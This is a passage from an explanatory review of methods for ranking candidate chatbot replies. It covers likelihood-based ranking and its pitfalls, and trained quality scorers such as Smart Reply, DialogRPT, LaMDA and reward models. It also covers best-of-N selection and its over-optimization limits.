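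Meister and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts had likelihoods below the range, so the test mostly shows that very likely text is worse, which the likelihood trap had already suggested. They also acknowledge that the theorem about typical sequences doesn't formally apply to ordinary language models, partly because a text, unlike a series of coin tosses, has to end. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) extends the theorem to the perplexity of text from language models.

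A more serious difficulty is that crowdworkers in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 study rated random samples below the output of every other method, even though random samples have typical likelihoods almost by definition. And on the prompt where fewer than 0.5% of samples lay beyond the turning point, that point was at the far end of the range, away from the typical samples in the middle. A more plausible explanation for the rise in ratings is that GPT-2's random samples often contain absurd tokens. Moving toward more likely text removes these before it introduces loops.

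Getting 100 heads is unusual, but being unusual isn't a fault in itself. To explain why people dislike very likely text, Meister and colleagues must also claim that it tells the reader too little. That claim is plausible for a chatbot that keeps saying "That sounds like so much fun!", but the coin example can't support it.

Garcés Arias and colleagues tested a sampling method based on typicality, which limits each draw to tokens that carry about the expected amount of information. Its strictest setting excluded 54.9% of the tokens that human writers had chosen. The same setting excluded about 54% of the model's probability, so the writers' words were no more typical than random draws from the model would have been. This is evidence against the idea that each word in human writing is typical, though a text can contain many surprising words and still carry a typical amount of information in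 total.

### Favoring likely texts below the cutoff

If ratings rise until log-likelihood reaches −58.09, a system should do well by favoring likely texts and discarding any above that value. Zhang and colleagues built such a method, called selective sampling. It draws complete texts at random, rejects those above the cutoff, and keeps each of the rest with a probability that increases with its likelihood.

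This effectively applies a temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens. Suppose a model can write only four texts. Two begin with A and have probabilities of 10% and 40%, and two begin with B and have probabilities of 25% each. A and B are equally likely as first tokens, so changing the temperature for the first token leaves them at 50% each. A temperature of 0.5 for whole texts squares all four probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The share of texts that begin with A rises to 58%, because A leads to the most likely text.

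Crowdworkers rated selective sampling below ordinary low-temperature sampling, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling, even when it excluded the highest-likelihood replies that form the trap. This was probably partly because it used a single cutoff for all prompts. Nucleus sampling, which limits each draw to the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen level, did best when Zhang and colleagues compared settings with little variety.

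Another experiment suggests that total likelihood doesn't capture everything raters value. Zhang and colleagues paired texts from various methods with random samples that had the same total log-likelihood. Raters clearly preferred texts drawn at a temperature of 0.7 to equally likely random samples, but the results for other settings were less clear. One possible reason for the preference is that a random sample can contain an absurd token and still reach the same total if its other tokens are very predictable, whereas a low temperature makes absurd tokens less likely to be drawn.

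For sample-and-rank, too, drawing better candidates in the first place may do more good than ranking a larger number of poor ones.

### Training likelihood to follow quality

Developers can try to remove the trap, rather than avoid it, by changing the model's probabilities. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) describes an extra stage of training for this purpose. This stage compares complete texts with one another, which ordinary training does not do.

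In the extra stage, the trained model first writes several candidates for each input. A similarity function compares each candidate with the text a person wrote, using the model's internal representations of short stretches of words. Training then makes the more similar candidates likelier than the less similar ones. For a better candidate $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, the most successful version minimizes

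$$\max\bigl(0,\; \beta - \log P(y^+ \mid x) + \log P(y^- \mid x)\bigr)$$

The penalty is zero once the better candidate's total is higher by at least the margin $\beta$. For example, if a person had answered the Lisbon message with another question about food, the custard tart question (total −12.0) would count as better than "Nice!" (total −3.5). With a margin of 1, the penalty is 1 + 12.0 − 3.5 = 9.5, and training raises the question's probability and lowers that of "Nice!" until the question's total is higher by 1. A second term keeps the model's predictions from moving too far from the original ones.

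Zhao and colleagues tested this mainly on summarization. On four datasets, models without the extra calibration stage got worse once the number of candidates passed an optimum, much as Meena did. Calibrated models kept improving up to 20 candidates, the most tested. Dropping the length correction lowered the original models' average score by about 5%, but made almost no difference after calibration. With the correction in place, calibration cut the share of Reddit-post summaries with immediately repeated phrases from 0.90% to 0.12%, close to the 0.09% in human summaries.

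This may not carry over well to conversation. The scores measured word overlap with reference texts, and no one rated how pleasant the output was to read. Unlike a good summary, which should resemble its reference, a good reply can be completely different from the one a person happened to send. Twenty candidates is also far fewer than the 400 tried with Meena.

Calibration also changes what the likelihood measures. Ordinary likelihood estimates how often people would write a given text, while calibrated likelihood also reflects how good the text is, or at least how close it is to a reference. Good results with calibrated likelihood therefore don't show that ranking by ordinary likelihood works.

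### Detectors and trivial text generators

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* that large language models often fall into repetition and dull vocabulary in open-ended writing, which they call the likelihood trap. They adjusted the model's token scores before it sampled each token, without further training, and found that this made the text more varied and coherent.

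In the same year, Garcés Arias and colleagues compared human ratings of 300 texts with each text's "machine probability", a classifier's estimate of the probability that a machine wrote it. They found almost no correlation (0.097, p = 0.092). This need not conflict with the 2020 curve, because machine probability is a different measure from likelihood. The classifier bases its estimate on both the text's mean log-likelihood under a separate model and the variety of its wording.

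The classifier gives high scores to opposite kinds of bad text. One printed example from beam search lists the command of one battalion after another in nearly identical sentences, and scores 1.00. Another is a jumble of broken words and scores 0.88. The first would be near the top of a likelihood ranking and the second near the bottom, so a measure that gives both high scores can't show a rise and then a fall.

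Even when ratings are compared with likelihood itself, a correlation near zero would be compatible with the trap. If five texts in order of likelihood received ratings of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation would be zero even though the ratings rise and then fall. The average ratings in the 2026 study are more informative. Beam search received 2.00 out of 5, the lowest of the methods. Contrastive search, which penalizes repetition as it generates text, received 2.30, and human text received 3.26.

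In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) show how badly a likelihood score can fail when nothing else restricts the text. They built four generators that involve no training. One, Periodic-400, repeats a list of the 400 most common tokens, in order of frequency, until it has written 1,024 tokens. Its output begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of".

GPT-2 gave this list a perplexity of 19.6, almost as good as the 17.1 for real web text and better than 11 of the 12 trained models in the comparison. The repetition probably explains most of the low perplexity. If every token after the first 400 were a perfectly predictable copy, the first 400 could have a perplexity of about 2,000 and the overall figure would still be 19.6. Franca and Tong prove that a generator gets the best possible perplexity by always writing the sequence to which the scoring model assigns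 the highest probability.

Franca and Tong had language models compare texts in pairs and turned the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. With one judge, NVIDIA's Nemotron, Periodic-400 came last with a rating of 679, while real text got 2,553. Three of the four judges ranked all the trivial generators below every trained model, while the fourth called too many ties to separate them clearly. People compared only the trained models and real text, so the low ratings for the trivial generators come entirely from language models.

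In the 2020 experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate short continuations that GPT-2 had both written and scored. Franca and Tong instead used GPT-2 to score long texts from other sources, written without a prompt. These differences matter for ranking because a chatbot that ranks its own samples is very unlikely to have a list of common tokens among them, but it can easily have a sentence that it has already sent.

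## Scorers trained to recognise a good reply

A system can also choose among candidates with a quality scorer, a model trained to estimate how good a reply is. Google tried both approaches in Smart Reply, an email feature that suggests short replies. The 2016 version ranked suggestions by likelihood. The 2017 version used a trained matching score instead, but its developers ended up giving likelihood some weight again.

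### Smart Reply in 2016 and 2017

*Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) describes both versions. A classifier first estimates whether the user would send a short reply, so that spam and newsletters get no suggestions. The system then ranks a fixed set of replies, which Google selected from millions of common messages, and typically shows three. The set contains only replies that people often send, so the ranking never has to reject gibberish.

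The 2016 version ranked replies by total log-likelihood, using a beam search limited to the openings of replies in the set. It also needed corrections for the usual faults of likelihood. An adjustment to the scores kept very common replies from dominating, and a clustering step removed near-duplicate suggestions. A further rule ensured that if two suggestions meant yes, the third meant no, and vice versa.

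The 2017 version converts the email into one list of numbers and each reply into another. To score a match, the system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results (the dot product). Google can compute the lists for all the replies in advance, which makes the search very fast.

Henderson and colleagues collected about 300 million pairs of emails and replies and trained the network on small batches of, for example, 50 pairs. For each email in a batch, the network had to score the true reply above the other 49 replies, which served as negative examples. On test emails, the best version picked the true reply out of 100 candidates 52% of the time.

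### Why random negatives favor specific replies

The matching score favored long and specific replies, the opposite fault to likelihood's. Henderson and colleagues attribute this to the negative examples, which are random draws from the data. Common replies therefore appear as wrong answers far more often than rare ones.

Suppose "Yes, I did." makes up 2% of all replies, and 4% of replies to emails asking whether someone has printed a document. "It's printed." makes up 0.001% of all replies and 1% of replies to those emails. Among the 49 negatives in a batch, "Yes, I did." appears about once on average. "It's printed." appears about once in 2,000 batches, so training almost never lowers its score.

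The size of the bias follows from how the batches are made. One reply in the batch comes from the distribution $P(y \mid x)$ of replies to this email, and the others come from the distribution $P(y)$ of replies in general. The probability that a given reply is the true one is therefore proportional to $P(y \mid x)/P(y)$. The network represents this probability as proportional to $e^{S(x,y)}$, where $S(x,y)$ is the matching score. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the score approaches

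$$S(x,y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y) + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every reply, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The rest is the mutual-information score at full weight, which Li and colleagues had proposed to reduce replies like "I don't know". In the example, "Yes, I did." is twice as common after this email as in general, while "It's printed." is 1,000 times as common. "It's printed." therefore scores far higher, although people send it only a quarter as often in reply to this email.

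To bring generic replies back, Henderson and colleagues added the log-likelihood of the reply under a language model that doesn't see the email, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. If that model's estimate of $P(y)$ is accurate, the new score is

$$S(x,y) + \alpha \log P(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - (1-\alpha)\log P(y) + c(x)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this score ranks replies by mutual information, and at $\alpha = 1$ by ordinary likelihood. In the example, "Yes, I did." comes first once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.82. Smart Reply's developers thus arrived at the same kind of weighted score as Li and colleagues, but started from mutual information rather than likelihood.

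### When a generic reply is useful

Henderson and colleagues give suggested replies to the email "Did you manage to print the document?" Without the added term, the suggestions are "It's printed.", "I have printed it." and "Yes, all done." With it, they are "Yes, I did.", "Yes, it's done." and "No, I didn't." Only the second list includes a reply for a user who didn't print the document.

Google tested successive versions on live traffic, measuring how often users clicked a suggestion when they saw one. The table compares each version with the one from 2016.

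| Version | Click rate | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | 67% | 10% |
| Log-likelihood term added | 88% | 10% |
| Better training sample and network | 104% | 10% |
| Faster search | 104% | 1% |

The likelihood term raised the click rate by almost a third. This is good evidence that generic replies help in Smart Reply, because the ranking formula was the only listed change at that step and the clicks came from people answering their own email. Henderson and colleagues give no margins of error, so the final 4% lead over the 2016 version may not mean much. They describe the new system as matching the 2016 version's quality with a small fraction of the computation.

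Generic suggestions work here because the user makes the final choice. Only the user knows whether the document has been printed, so the most useful list covers the likely answers. A plain "yes" and a plain "no" do this better than three ways of confirming a detail, and the user can easily ignore a suggestion that doesn't fit. A chatbot sends one reply that nobody filters first, so the other options on its list don't help the user. A click also shows only that a suggestion was close enough to what the user wanted to send, not that it was interesting.

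### Learning from Reddit votes

Chatbot developers need a sign of a good reply other than likelihood. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, used feedback from Reddit, where users vote on comments and reply to them. They started from Microsoft's DialoGPT chatbot and trained their ranker, DialogRPT, to score replies instead of writing them. Separate versions predict the number of direct replies to a comment, the length of the longest conversation that follows it, and its upvotes minus its downvotes.

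Raw vote counts would be a poor training target because a few threads get most of the attention and early comments get more votes than later ones. Gao and colleagues therefore used pairs of comments that answered the same message, were posted at most an hour apart and differed clearly in feedback. They trained the network to give the more successful comment the higher score. The full dataset had 133 million pairs, including those for a fourth task, distinguishing human replies from fake ones.

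They then tested how often each method picked the comment with more feedback from new pairs. A random guess is right half the time.

| Ranking method | More direct replies | Longer conversation | More net upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the reply | 51.3% | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Likelihood of the message given the reply | 57.1% | 55.7% | 56.0% |
| Length | 59.5% | 54.3% | 53.1% |
| Average feedback for each word | 59.6% | 58.4% | 57.1% |
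| DialogRPT | 75.2% | 69.5% | 68.3% |

Likelihood did no better than guessing. Looking up the usual amount of feedback for each word worked better, even though this ignores the message and word order. But people wrote all of these comments, so there was no broken text for likelihood to filter out.

A second test used replies written by machines. For each of 1,000 pairs, five judges chose the reply they would prefer to send or receive. Ranking by likelihood matched their choice 53.9% of the time, with a standard error of 3.3 points, so it may still have been no better than chance. Ranking by the likelihood of the message given the reply reached 54.8%. DialogRPT reached 79.2% when Gao and colleagues combined the three feedback scores and multiplied the result by the estimated probability that a person had written the reply.

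Votes probably contributed less to this than the figure suggests. The three feedback scores alone reached only 62.9%. Multiplying any one of them by the human-likeness estimate gave between 74.9% and 76.2%, so the kind of feedback made little difference. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the classifier that separates human replies from fake ones, although Gao and colleagues don't report how well it predicted the judges' choices by itself.

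### What votes fail to measure

DialogRPT penalizes dull replies. For the message "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), "Me too!" scored lowest on all three kinds of feedback. A question about how NLP works scored highest for leading to a long conversation, and an offer of a free textbook, with a link, scored highest for upvotes.

The textbook reply also shows that a ranker given only the text can't verify what a reply claims. A Reddit user who offers a textbook usually has one, but a chatbot can make the same offer about a book that doesn't exist.

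Votes also come mostly from bystanders, while a chatbot's reply is for one person. A comment that comforts someone after a bad day may matter a lot to that person but get only two upvotes. Words such as "anyone" and "guys" tended to attract direct replies because they address a crowd. When Gao and colleagues fitted a combination of the three scores to their judges' choices, the weights were 1.0 for net upvotes, 0.48 for long conversations and −0.50 for the number of direct replies. The judges, who were choosing a reply to send or receive, seem to have disliked replies aimed at a broad audience.

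Pairing comments doesn't remove every distortion. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research showing that posts of similar quality can get very different numbers of upvotes, partly because people follow other people's votes. In a busy thread, an hour's gap between paired comments can also affect their votes.

### LaMDA: one network that writes and scores

Google had people rate LaMDA's replies directly. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of chatbots with up to 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. Before any tuning, LaMDA chose its replies much as Meena had. It drew 16 candidates, sampling each token from the 40 most probable, and sent the one with the best score based on log-likelihood and length.

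For the tuned version, Google collected ratings of LaMDA's own replies. Crowd workers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and five other workers judged each reply. They judged whether it made sense and was specific, as in Meena's evaluation, and also whether it was interesting, for example because it was witty, insightful or likely to arouse curiosity. A reply counted as having a quality if at least three of the five said yes. As with Meena, a reply that failed one question automatically failed the later ones.

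Thoppilan and colleagues give the size of this dataset as 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another. The smaller number may include only LaMDA's turns. Ratings of whether replies were safe came from another 8,000 conversations, with 48,000 turns.

The same network learned to write replies and to rate them. A rating example is a line of plain text that contains the conversation, the reply, the name of a quality such as "sensible", and a 1 or a 0. Training on these examples teaches the network to predict only the final digit. To score a new candidate, the system adds the name of the quality and reads the probability that the next token is 1. The network has already processed the conversation and the reply, so each score takes only a few extra tokens of computation. The score is still a token probability, but it estimates how people would rate the reply rather than how likely they would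 be to write it.

The tuned system discards any candidate whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, then ranks the rest by

$$3 \times P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Here are some invented probabilities for the three Lisbon replies.

| | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "Nice!" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.91 |
| B, "so much fun!" | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 3.06 |
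| C, custard tarts | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 4.04 |

The custard tarts win easily, because the score no longer depends on how many people would have picked those exact words.

The weight of 3 protects sensibleness less than it seems to. Since an interesting reply must also be specific and sensible, a reply with a probability $s$ of making sense can score anywhere from $3s$ to $5s$. A reply with $s = 0.95$ can score as low as 2.85 if it is neither specific nor interesting. A reply with $s = 0.58$ can score 2.90 if it is certain to be specific and interesting whenever it makes sense, so the formula would choose it despite a 42% chance that it is nonsense.

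### How much of LaMDA's gain came from ranking

Crowd workers judged 92.3% of the largest tuned model's replies sensible on the 1,477 short conversations that Google had used for Meena. Thoppilan and colleagues estimate that a model without tuning might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to match this. Tuning improved sensibleness, specificity and interestingness at all three model sizes tested. The tuned model beat crowd workers on interestingness, but the researchers note that these workers had little training and little incentive to write anything witty.

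The gain can't all be credited to ranking, because Google also used the scorers to change the generator. It had them rate 2.5 million turns from the original training data, kept the 800,000 that scored as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and tuned LaMDA to write replies like those. Even a randomly chosen candidate from the tuned model would probably be better than one from the original. Separating the two effects would require ranking the tuned model's candidates by likelihood and the original model's candidates with the quality scorers. Thoppilan and colleagues instead treat the new generator, the safety filter and the new ranking as a single step when they break down the gains.

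The complete LaMDA could also use a search system, a calculator and a translator. In one test, the bots had to play Mount Everest and answer questions about it. Crowd workers found 65% of LaMDA's messages helpful, compared with 18% for the untuned model, but looking up facts could explain much of that difference.

The evaluation also used the same three questions whose answers the scorers had learned to predict, so it would miss faults those questions don't cover. Thoppilan and colleagues mention that LaMDA sometimes kept promising to answer a question later, tried to end the conversation too early or made up details about the user. A promise to answer later can score highly the first time LaMDA makes it.

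### Learning from the system's own bad replies

A fairer test of a ranker keeps the candidates the same and changes only how the system chooses among them. Several such tests come from the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams build chatbots for Alexa users. *Viola* (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021) describes a chatbot that collects candidates from several generators. Ranking these by likelihood would be awkward, because each model assigns probabilities differently. Viola used a poly-encoder, a network that compares a representation of each candidate with a representation of the conversation, somewhat as Smart Reply's matching score does.

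Annotators marked about 59,000 of Viola's candidates as good or bad. Cho and colleagues compared rankers on 488 turns kept out of training. They also tested the rankers on ConvAI2, a collection of conversations between people, by having each ranker pick the true reply from 20 candidates.

| Ranker | True reply on ConvAI2 | Good reply from Viola |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.0% | 54.9% |
| Amazon's conversation evaluator | 8.2% | 57.3% |
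| Standard poly-encoder | 66.5% | 58.2% |
| Tuned with random negatives | 70.3% | 59.1% |
| Tuned with Viola's bad replies | 68.2% | 69.5% |

The standard poly-encoder was 13 times as accurate as chance on ConvAI2 but barely better than a random pick on Viola's own candidates. More training with random negatives made no clear difference there. Training on bad replies that Viola had produced for the same conversation did help. A ranker can usually reject a random negative by detecting a change of subject, whereas a chatbot's real mistakes tend to be on topic.

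The annotators assumed that every reply was factually correct, so their labels did not teach this ranker to tell true replies from false ones. The ranker seemed to help with real users. In the week after Viola adopted it, the average rating rose from 3.36 to 3.40 out of 5, but technical failures and other factors also affected ratings during the competition.

Hu, Vulić and colleagues found the same problem in a system that handles tasks such as restaurant bookings (*Reranking Overgenerated Responses for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, 2022). The system generated 20 replies for each turn, and the researchers used BLEU to measure how much the chosen reply overlapped with the human one.

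| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 15.8 |
| Greedy search | 18.0 |
| Ranker trained on random negatives | 17.1 |
| Best ranker trained on the system's own replies | 20.0 |
| The same, with only human replies as good examples | 13.7 |

The ranker trained on random negatives picked the true reply from among 20 unrelated ones 77.2% of the time, but the replies it chose from the system's own output scored below those from greedy search. The best ranker learned from generated replies as both good and bad examples. A reply counted as good if it was closer in meaning to the human reply than the greedy reply was, and as bad otherwise.

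The last row is the most surprising, because the ranker did worse than a random pick when all the good examples came from people and all the bad ones from the system. It may have learned to tell human text from generated text, which helps little when every candidate is generated. This seems to conflict with DialogRPT, where a human-likeness classifier appeared to help a great deal, possibly because candidates in open conversation range from nonsense to quite good, so sounding human is a useful sign of quality, while 20 versions of the same booking message differ only in small ways. Hu and colleagues also measured this effect with BLEU, not with human judges.

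The difference was much smaller in human judgements than in BLEU scores. Six participants each compared replies for 100 dialogues. They preferred one type of reranker to greedy search 57.8% of the time, but another only 49.5% of the time, and they often disagreed with each other. Many of the replies were so similar that neither was clearly better.

*Proto* (2021), by another Alexa Prize team, compares a poly-encoder with DialogRPT's human-likeness classifier, but not with DialogRPT's scores trained on votes. The comparison is based on individual examples. Both rankers tended to reject replies with factual or grammatical errors, but the poly-encoder often chose replies that read like definitions.

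### Predicting when users will complain

Labelling thousands of candidates by hand is slow, and users already show when a reply has gone wrong. See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, used this signal in Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's Alexa Prize bot. For part of its conversation, the bot drew 20 replies from GPT-2, removed those that repeated earlier phrases, kept those that contained a question, and sent the longest, because long replies tended to be more substantive. This ranking favoured length, which total log-likelihood penalises.

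See and Manning collected 393,841 of the bot's replies, each with the conversation before it and the user's next remark. They hand-labelled 3,240 user remarks for signs of dissatisfaction, such as asking what the bot meant, criticising it or trying to stop the conversation. A classifier labelled the rest by comparing them with the hand-labelled ones. See and Manning trained another model to predict, before the bot sends a reply, whether the user will respond with dissatisfaction. In a human evaluation, ranking candidates by this prediction selected better replies.

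It is a little surprising that this worked, because the labels are so noisy. In a random sample of 100 replies, 53 contained an error, but users immediately complained about only 8 of those. Some users patiently explained facts about the world to the bot instead. The most common sign of dissatisfaction was wanting to end the conversation, which every user eventually does, and some users complained about privacy after replies that most people wouldn't mind. A predictor trained on these labels will learn more about the mistakes that annoy people than about the ones they tolerate.

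Repetition predicted six of the eight kinds of user dissatisfaction, more than any other error. A ranker trained on complaints should therefore learn to avoid repeated questions, which likelihood ranking tends to select.

Users' next messages still carry some of this information. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) compares users' messages with their reports of whether they were dissatisfied and finds that a classifier can detect dissatisfaction to some extent. Changes from a user's earlier behaviour and style were a useful clue. The study detects dissatisfaction only after the fact and doesn't use it to choose replies.

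### Probability and quality on the same list

In *PICK*, Wilie, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison with likelihood. Their chatbots received a snippet from Wikipedia and had to use it in conversation. A beam search produced ten candidates, and the system sent either the most probable one or the one with the highest quality score. Both methods used the same generator and search, but the quality ranking also filtered out candidates with repeated or extremely long words.

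The quality score needed no new training. Half of it was the word overlap between the reply and the snippet, and the other half came from FED, an existing measure that uses DialoGPT to estimate how likely various follow-up remarks would be after the reply. A reply loses points if it makes a remark such as "That makes no sense!" more likely. FED also uses likelihoods, but like See and Manning's predictor, it evaluates the listener's reaction rather than the reply itself.

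Crowd workers rated 100 replies from each system from 1 to 4, for faithfulness to the snippet and relevance to the conversation.

| Generator and rating | Most probable | Best quality score | Human reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, faithfulness | 2.26 | 2.49 | 2.64 |
| GPT-2, relevance | 1.48 | 1.86 | 2.09 |
| T5, faithfulness | 2.51 | 2.56 | 2.64 |
| T5, relevance | 1.87 | 2.01 | 2.09 |

The quality score did better in every comparison, and every difference except the one in T5's faithfulness is statistically significant. For GPT-2, changing the ranking closed more than half the gap with human replies on both measures. So for this kind of conversation, the list already contained better replies, which likelihood ranked too low.

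The individual choices are less convincing. In one example, a user says that the singer Axl Rose was known for throwing tantrums. The most probable reply repeats this, while the quality score selects a line from the snippet about media outlets naming Rose one of the greatest singers of all time, which is more informative but hardly answers the remark. Wilie and colleagues found that the score sometimes selected a poor reply because the reply copied so much of the snippet, and that the score did badly when the snippet was unrelated to the conversation.

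*EmoStance* (Jin, Ge and Tian, 2026) used a newer model and a much narrower idea of quality. Its system predicts what emotional stance a reply should take, such as reassurance or shared excitement. It then draws four replies from a version of the language model Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions, and sends the one that best matches the predicted stance. Judges preferred this reply to a single draw in 156 cases, preferred the single draw in 73, and chose neither in 71.

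Drawing four replies instead of one took four times as long, 1.33 seconds compared with 0.33. Writing the candidates took almost all of that time, and scoring them took about 0.5%. Ranking the same four by likelihood would have added almost no time, but the human comparison didn't include this ranking. Part of the 156-to-73 result could therefore come from having four replies to choose from, whichever scorer was used.

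## Reward models and best-of-N selection

A reward model learns to score the quality of replies from people's choices between two replies. In best-of-N selection, the system generates N replies and sends the one the reward model scores highest. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI used both to summarize Reddit posts. They also tested how well reward models, likelihood and length predict which of two texts people prefer.

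### Training on pairs

Labelers read a post and two summaries of it and picked the better summary, which gave a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. To make the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that already wrote summaries and added a layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a post $x$ and a summary $y$. If a labeler preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

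The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person would choose $y^+$. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for $y^+$ gives 88%. Suppose a reward model for chat gives the question about custard tarts a score of 1.5 and "Nice!" a score of −0.5. If the labeler chose the question, the loss is only 0.13 and training changes the scores little. If the labeler chose "Nice!", the loss is 2.13 and training changes them much more.

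The loss and the ranking depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change neither. LaMDA's scorers, by contrast, learned from yes-or-no judgements of single replies.

No reward model can match every human choice, because people disagree. In a sample of comparisons, OpenAI's labelers agreed with its researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

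### Predicting which summary people prefer

The table shows how often each method picked the same summary as a labeler. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model at the same temperature, as candidate replies do. The reward model and the model that computed the log-likelihoods each had 6.7 billion parameters.

| Summaries written by | Reward model | Log-likelihood | Longer summary | Another labeler |
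|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-billion model, Reddit posts | 70.8% | 61.9% | 54.4% | 68.6% |
| 6.7-billion model, Reddit posts | 69.7% | 54.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| The same size, trained on human feedback | 62.3% | 47.3% | 55.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7-billion model, news articles | 66.5% | 47.6% | 62.4% | 66.9% |

The reward model agreed with a labeler about as often as another labeler did, even on the news articles, although its training comparisons all came from Reddit. Likelihood did worse than the reward model in every row, and worse than picking the longer summary in three of the four.

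On the Reddit posts, likelihood became less useful as the generator improved. It was a fair guide for comparing the small model's summaries but did slightly worse than chance on those from the model trained on human feedback. This would make sense if likelihood helps mainly by rejecting broken text, since a better generator writes less of it.

Length probably explains part of why likelihood predicted labelers' preferences poorly. The likelier summary was the longer one only 26% to 36% of the time, while labelers leaned toward longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues appear to have used total log-likelihood, and the mean per token might have done better. But a preference for short text wasn't enough by itself to make likelihood a poor predictor. Among the small model's summaries, the likelier one was the longer one only 28% of the time, yet labelers preferred it 62% of the time.

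### How far best-of-N moves the output

Choosing among more candidates moves the system's replies further from what the generator would normally write. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of a log ratio over the replies the system sends. The ratio is the probability that the system sends a reply divided by the probability that the generator writes it. The divergence is in nats if the logarithm is natural.

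The divergence has a simple formula if no two draws are ever the same. Let $u$ be the percentile of the sent reply by score, from 0 to 1, among everything the generator might write. As in the selection formula given earlier, the best of $N$ draws falls below $u$ with probability $u^N$, so the density of $u$ is $Nu^{N-1}$. For a single draw the density is 1. The divergence is therefore

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\bigl(N u^{N-1}\bigr)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

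Stiennon and colleagues, like many researchers after them, treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. As N grows, best-of-N selects the better output almost every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit.

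They also proved an upper limit on the win rate, which is how often the chosen reply scores higher than a separate single draw. Each of $N+1$ independent draws is equally likely to be the best, so the separate draw wins at least one time in $N+1$, apart from ties.

| Number of replies, N | Divergence, at most | Win rate by the scorer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 20 | 2.05 nats | 95.2% |
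| 400 | 4.99 nats | 99.75% |
| 8,192 | 8.01 nats | 99.99% |

With 20 candidates (2.05 nats), the system is typically about eight times as likely to send the reply it picks as a single draw is to produce it. With 400 candidates (4.99 nats), it is almost 150 times as likely. Going from 20 to 400 therefore moves the output much further from single draws but adds only about 4.5 points to the win rate, even if the scorer is the judge.

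For long replies the bound is nearly exact, because two draws are almost never identical. For short chat replies the divergence can be well below the bound. Suppose a bad reward model gives its top score to "Nice!", which the generator writes 3% of the time. With 400 candidates, the system would almost always send "Nice!", and the divergence would be log(1/0.03), or 3.5 nats, while the bound is 5.0.

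Like the selection formula, these limits hold for any score, including Meena's ranking by likelihood.

### When more candidates make replies worse

Over-optimization means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they trained a summarizer to maximize the score from an early reward model. Mild training improved the summaries, but with stronger training people liked them less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. The worst ones were long and odd, though they still gave the rough gist of the post.

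Best-of-N can also over-optimise, because a reward model can be accurate on ordinary replies and badly wrong on rare ones. If one reply in 1,000 is terrible but gets the highest score, the error would barely affect the model's measured accuracy on random replies. But best-of-20 would select such a reply 2% of the time, best-of-400 33% of the time and best-of-8,192 almost always.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze this trade-off mathematically. They assume that each reply has a true quality, which the reward model estimates with a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the generator's ordinary replies. They then compare best-of-N's average true quality with that of an ideal policy. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and $N$ isn't too small, the shortfall is at most a constant times

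$$\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

$C$ measures how rarely the generator writes the replies that the ideal policy would send. As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks because a larger set is more likely to contain a good reply, but the second term grows because the set is also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates. The best $N$ balances these two effects, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to determine, especially for an individual prompt.

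Even with the best $N$, best-of-N can provably do worse than the best possible method. Ignoring logarithms, the bound on its shortfall is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error, while the bound for the best possible method is proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the error fell to an eighth, the bound for best-of-N would fall to a quarter and the bound for the best method to an eighth.

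### A more cautious way to choose

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, doesn't always send the top-scoring reply. It gives each reply a weight of

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

The developer sets $\beta$, which controls how cautious the selection is, and the algorithm finds the $\lambda$ that makes the average weight 1. It then randomly accepts or rejects replies so that each reply's chance of being sent is roughly proportional to its weight.

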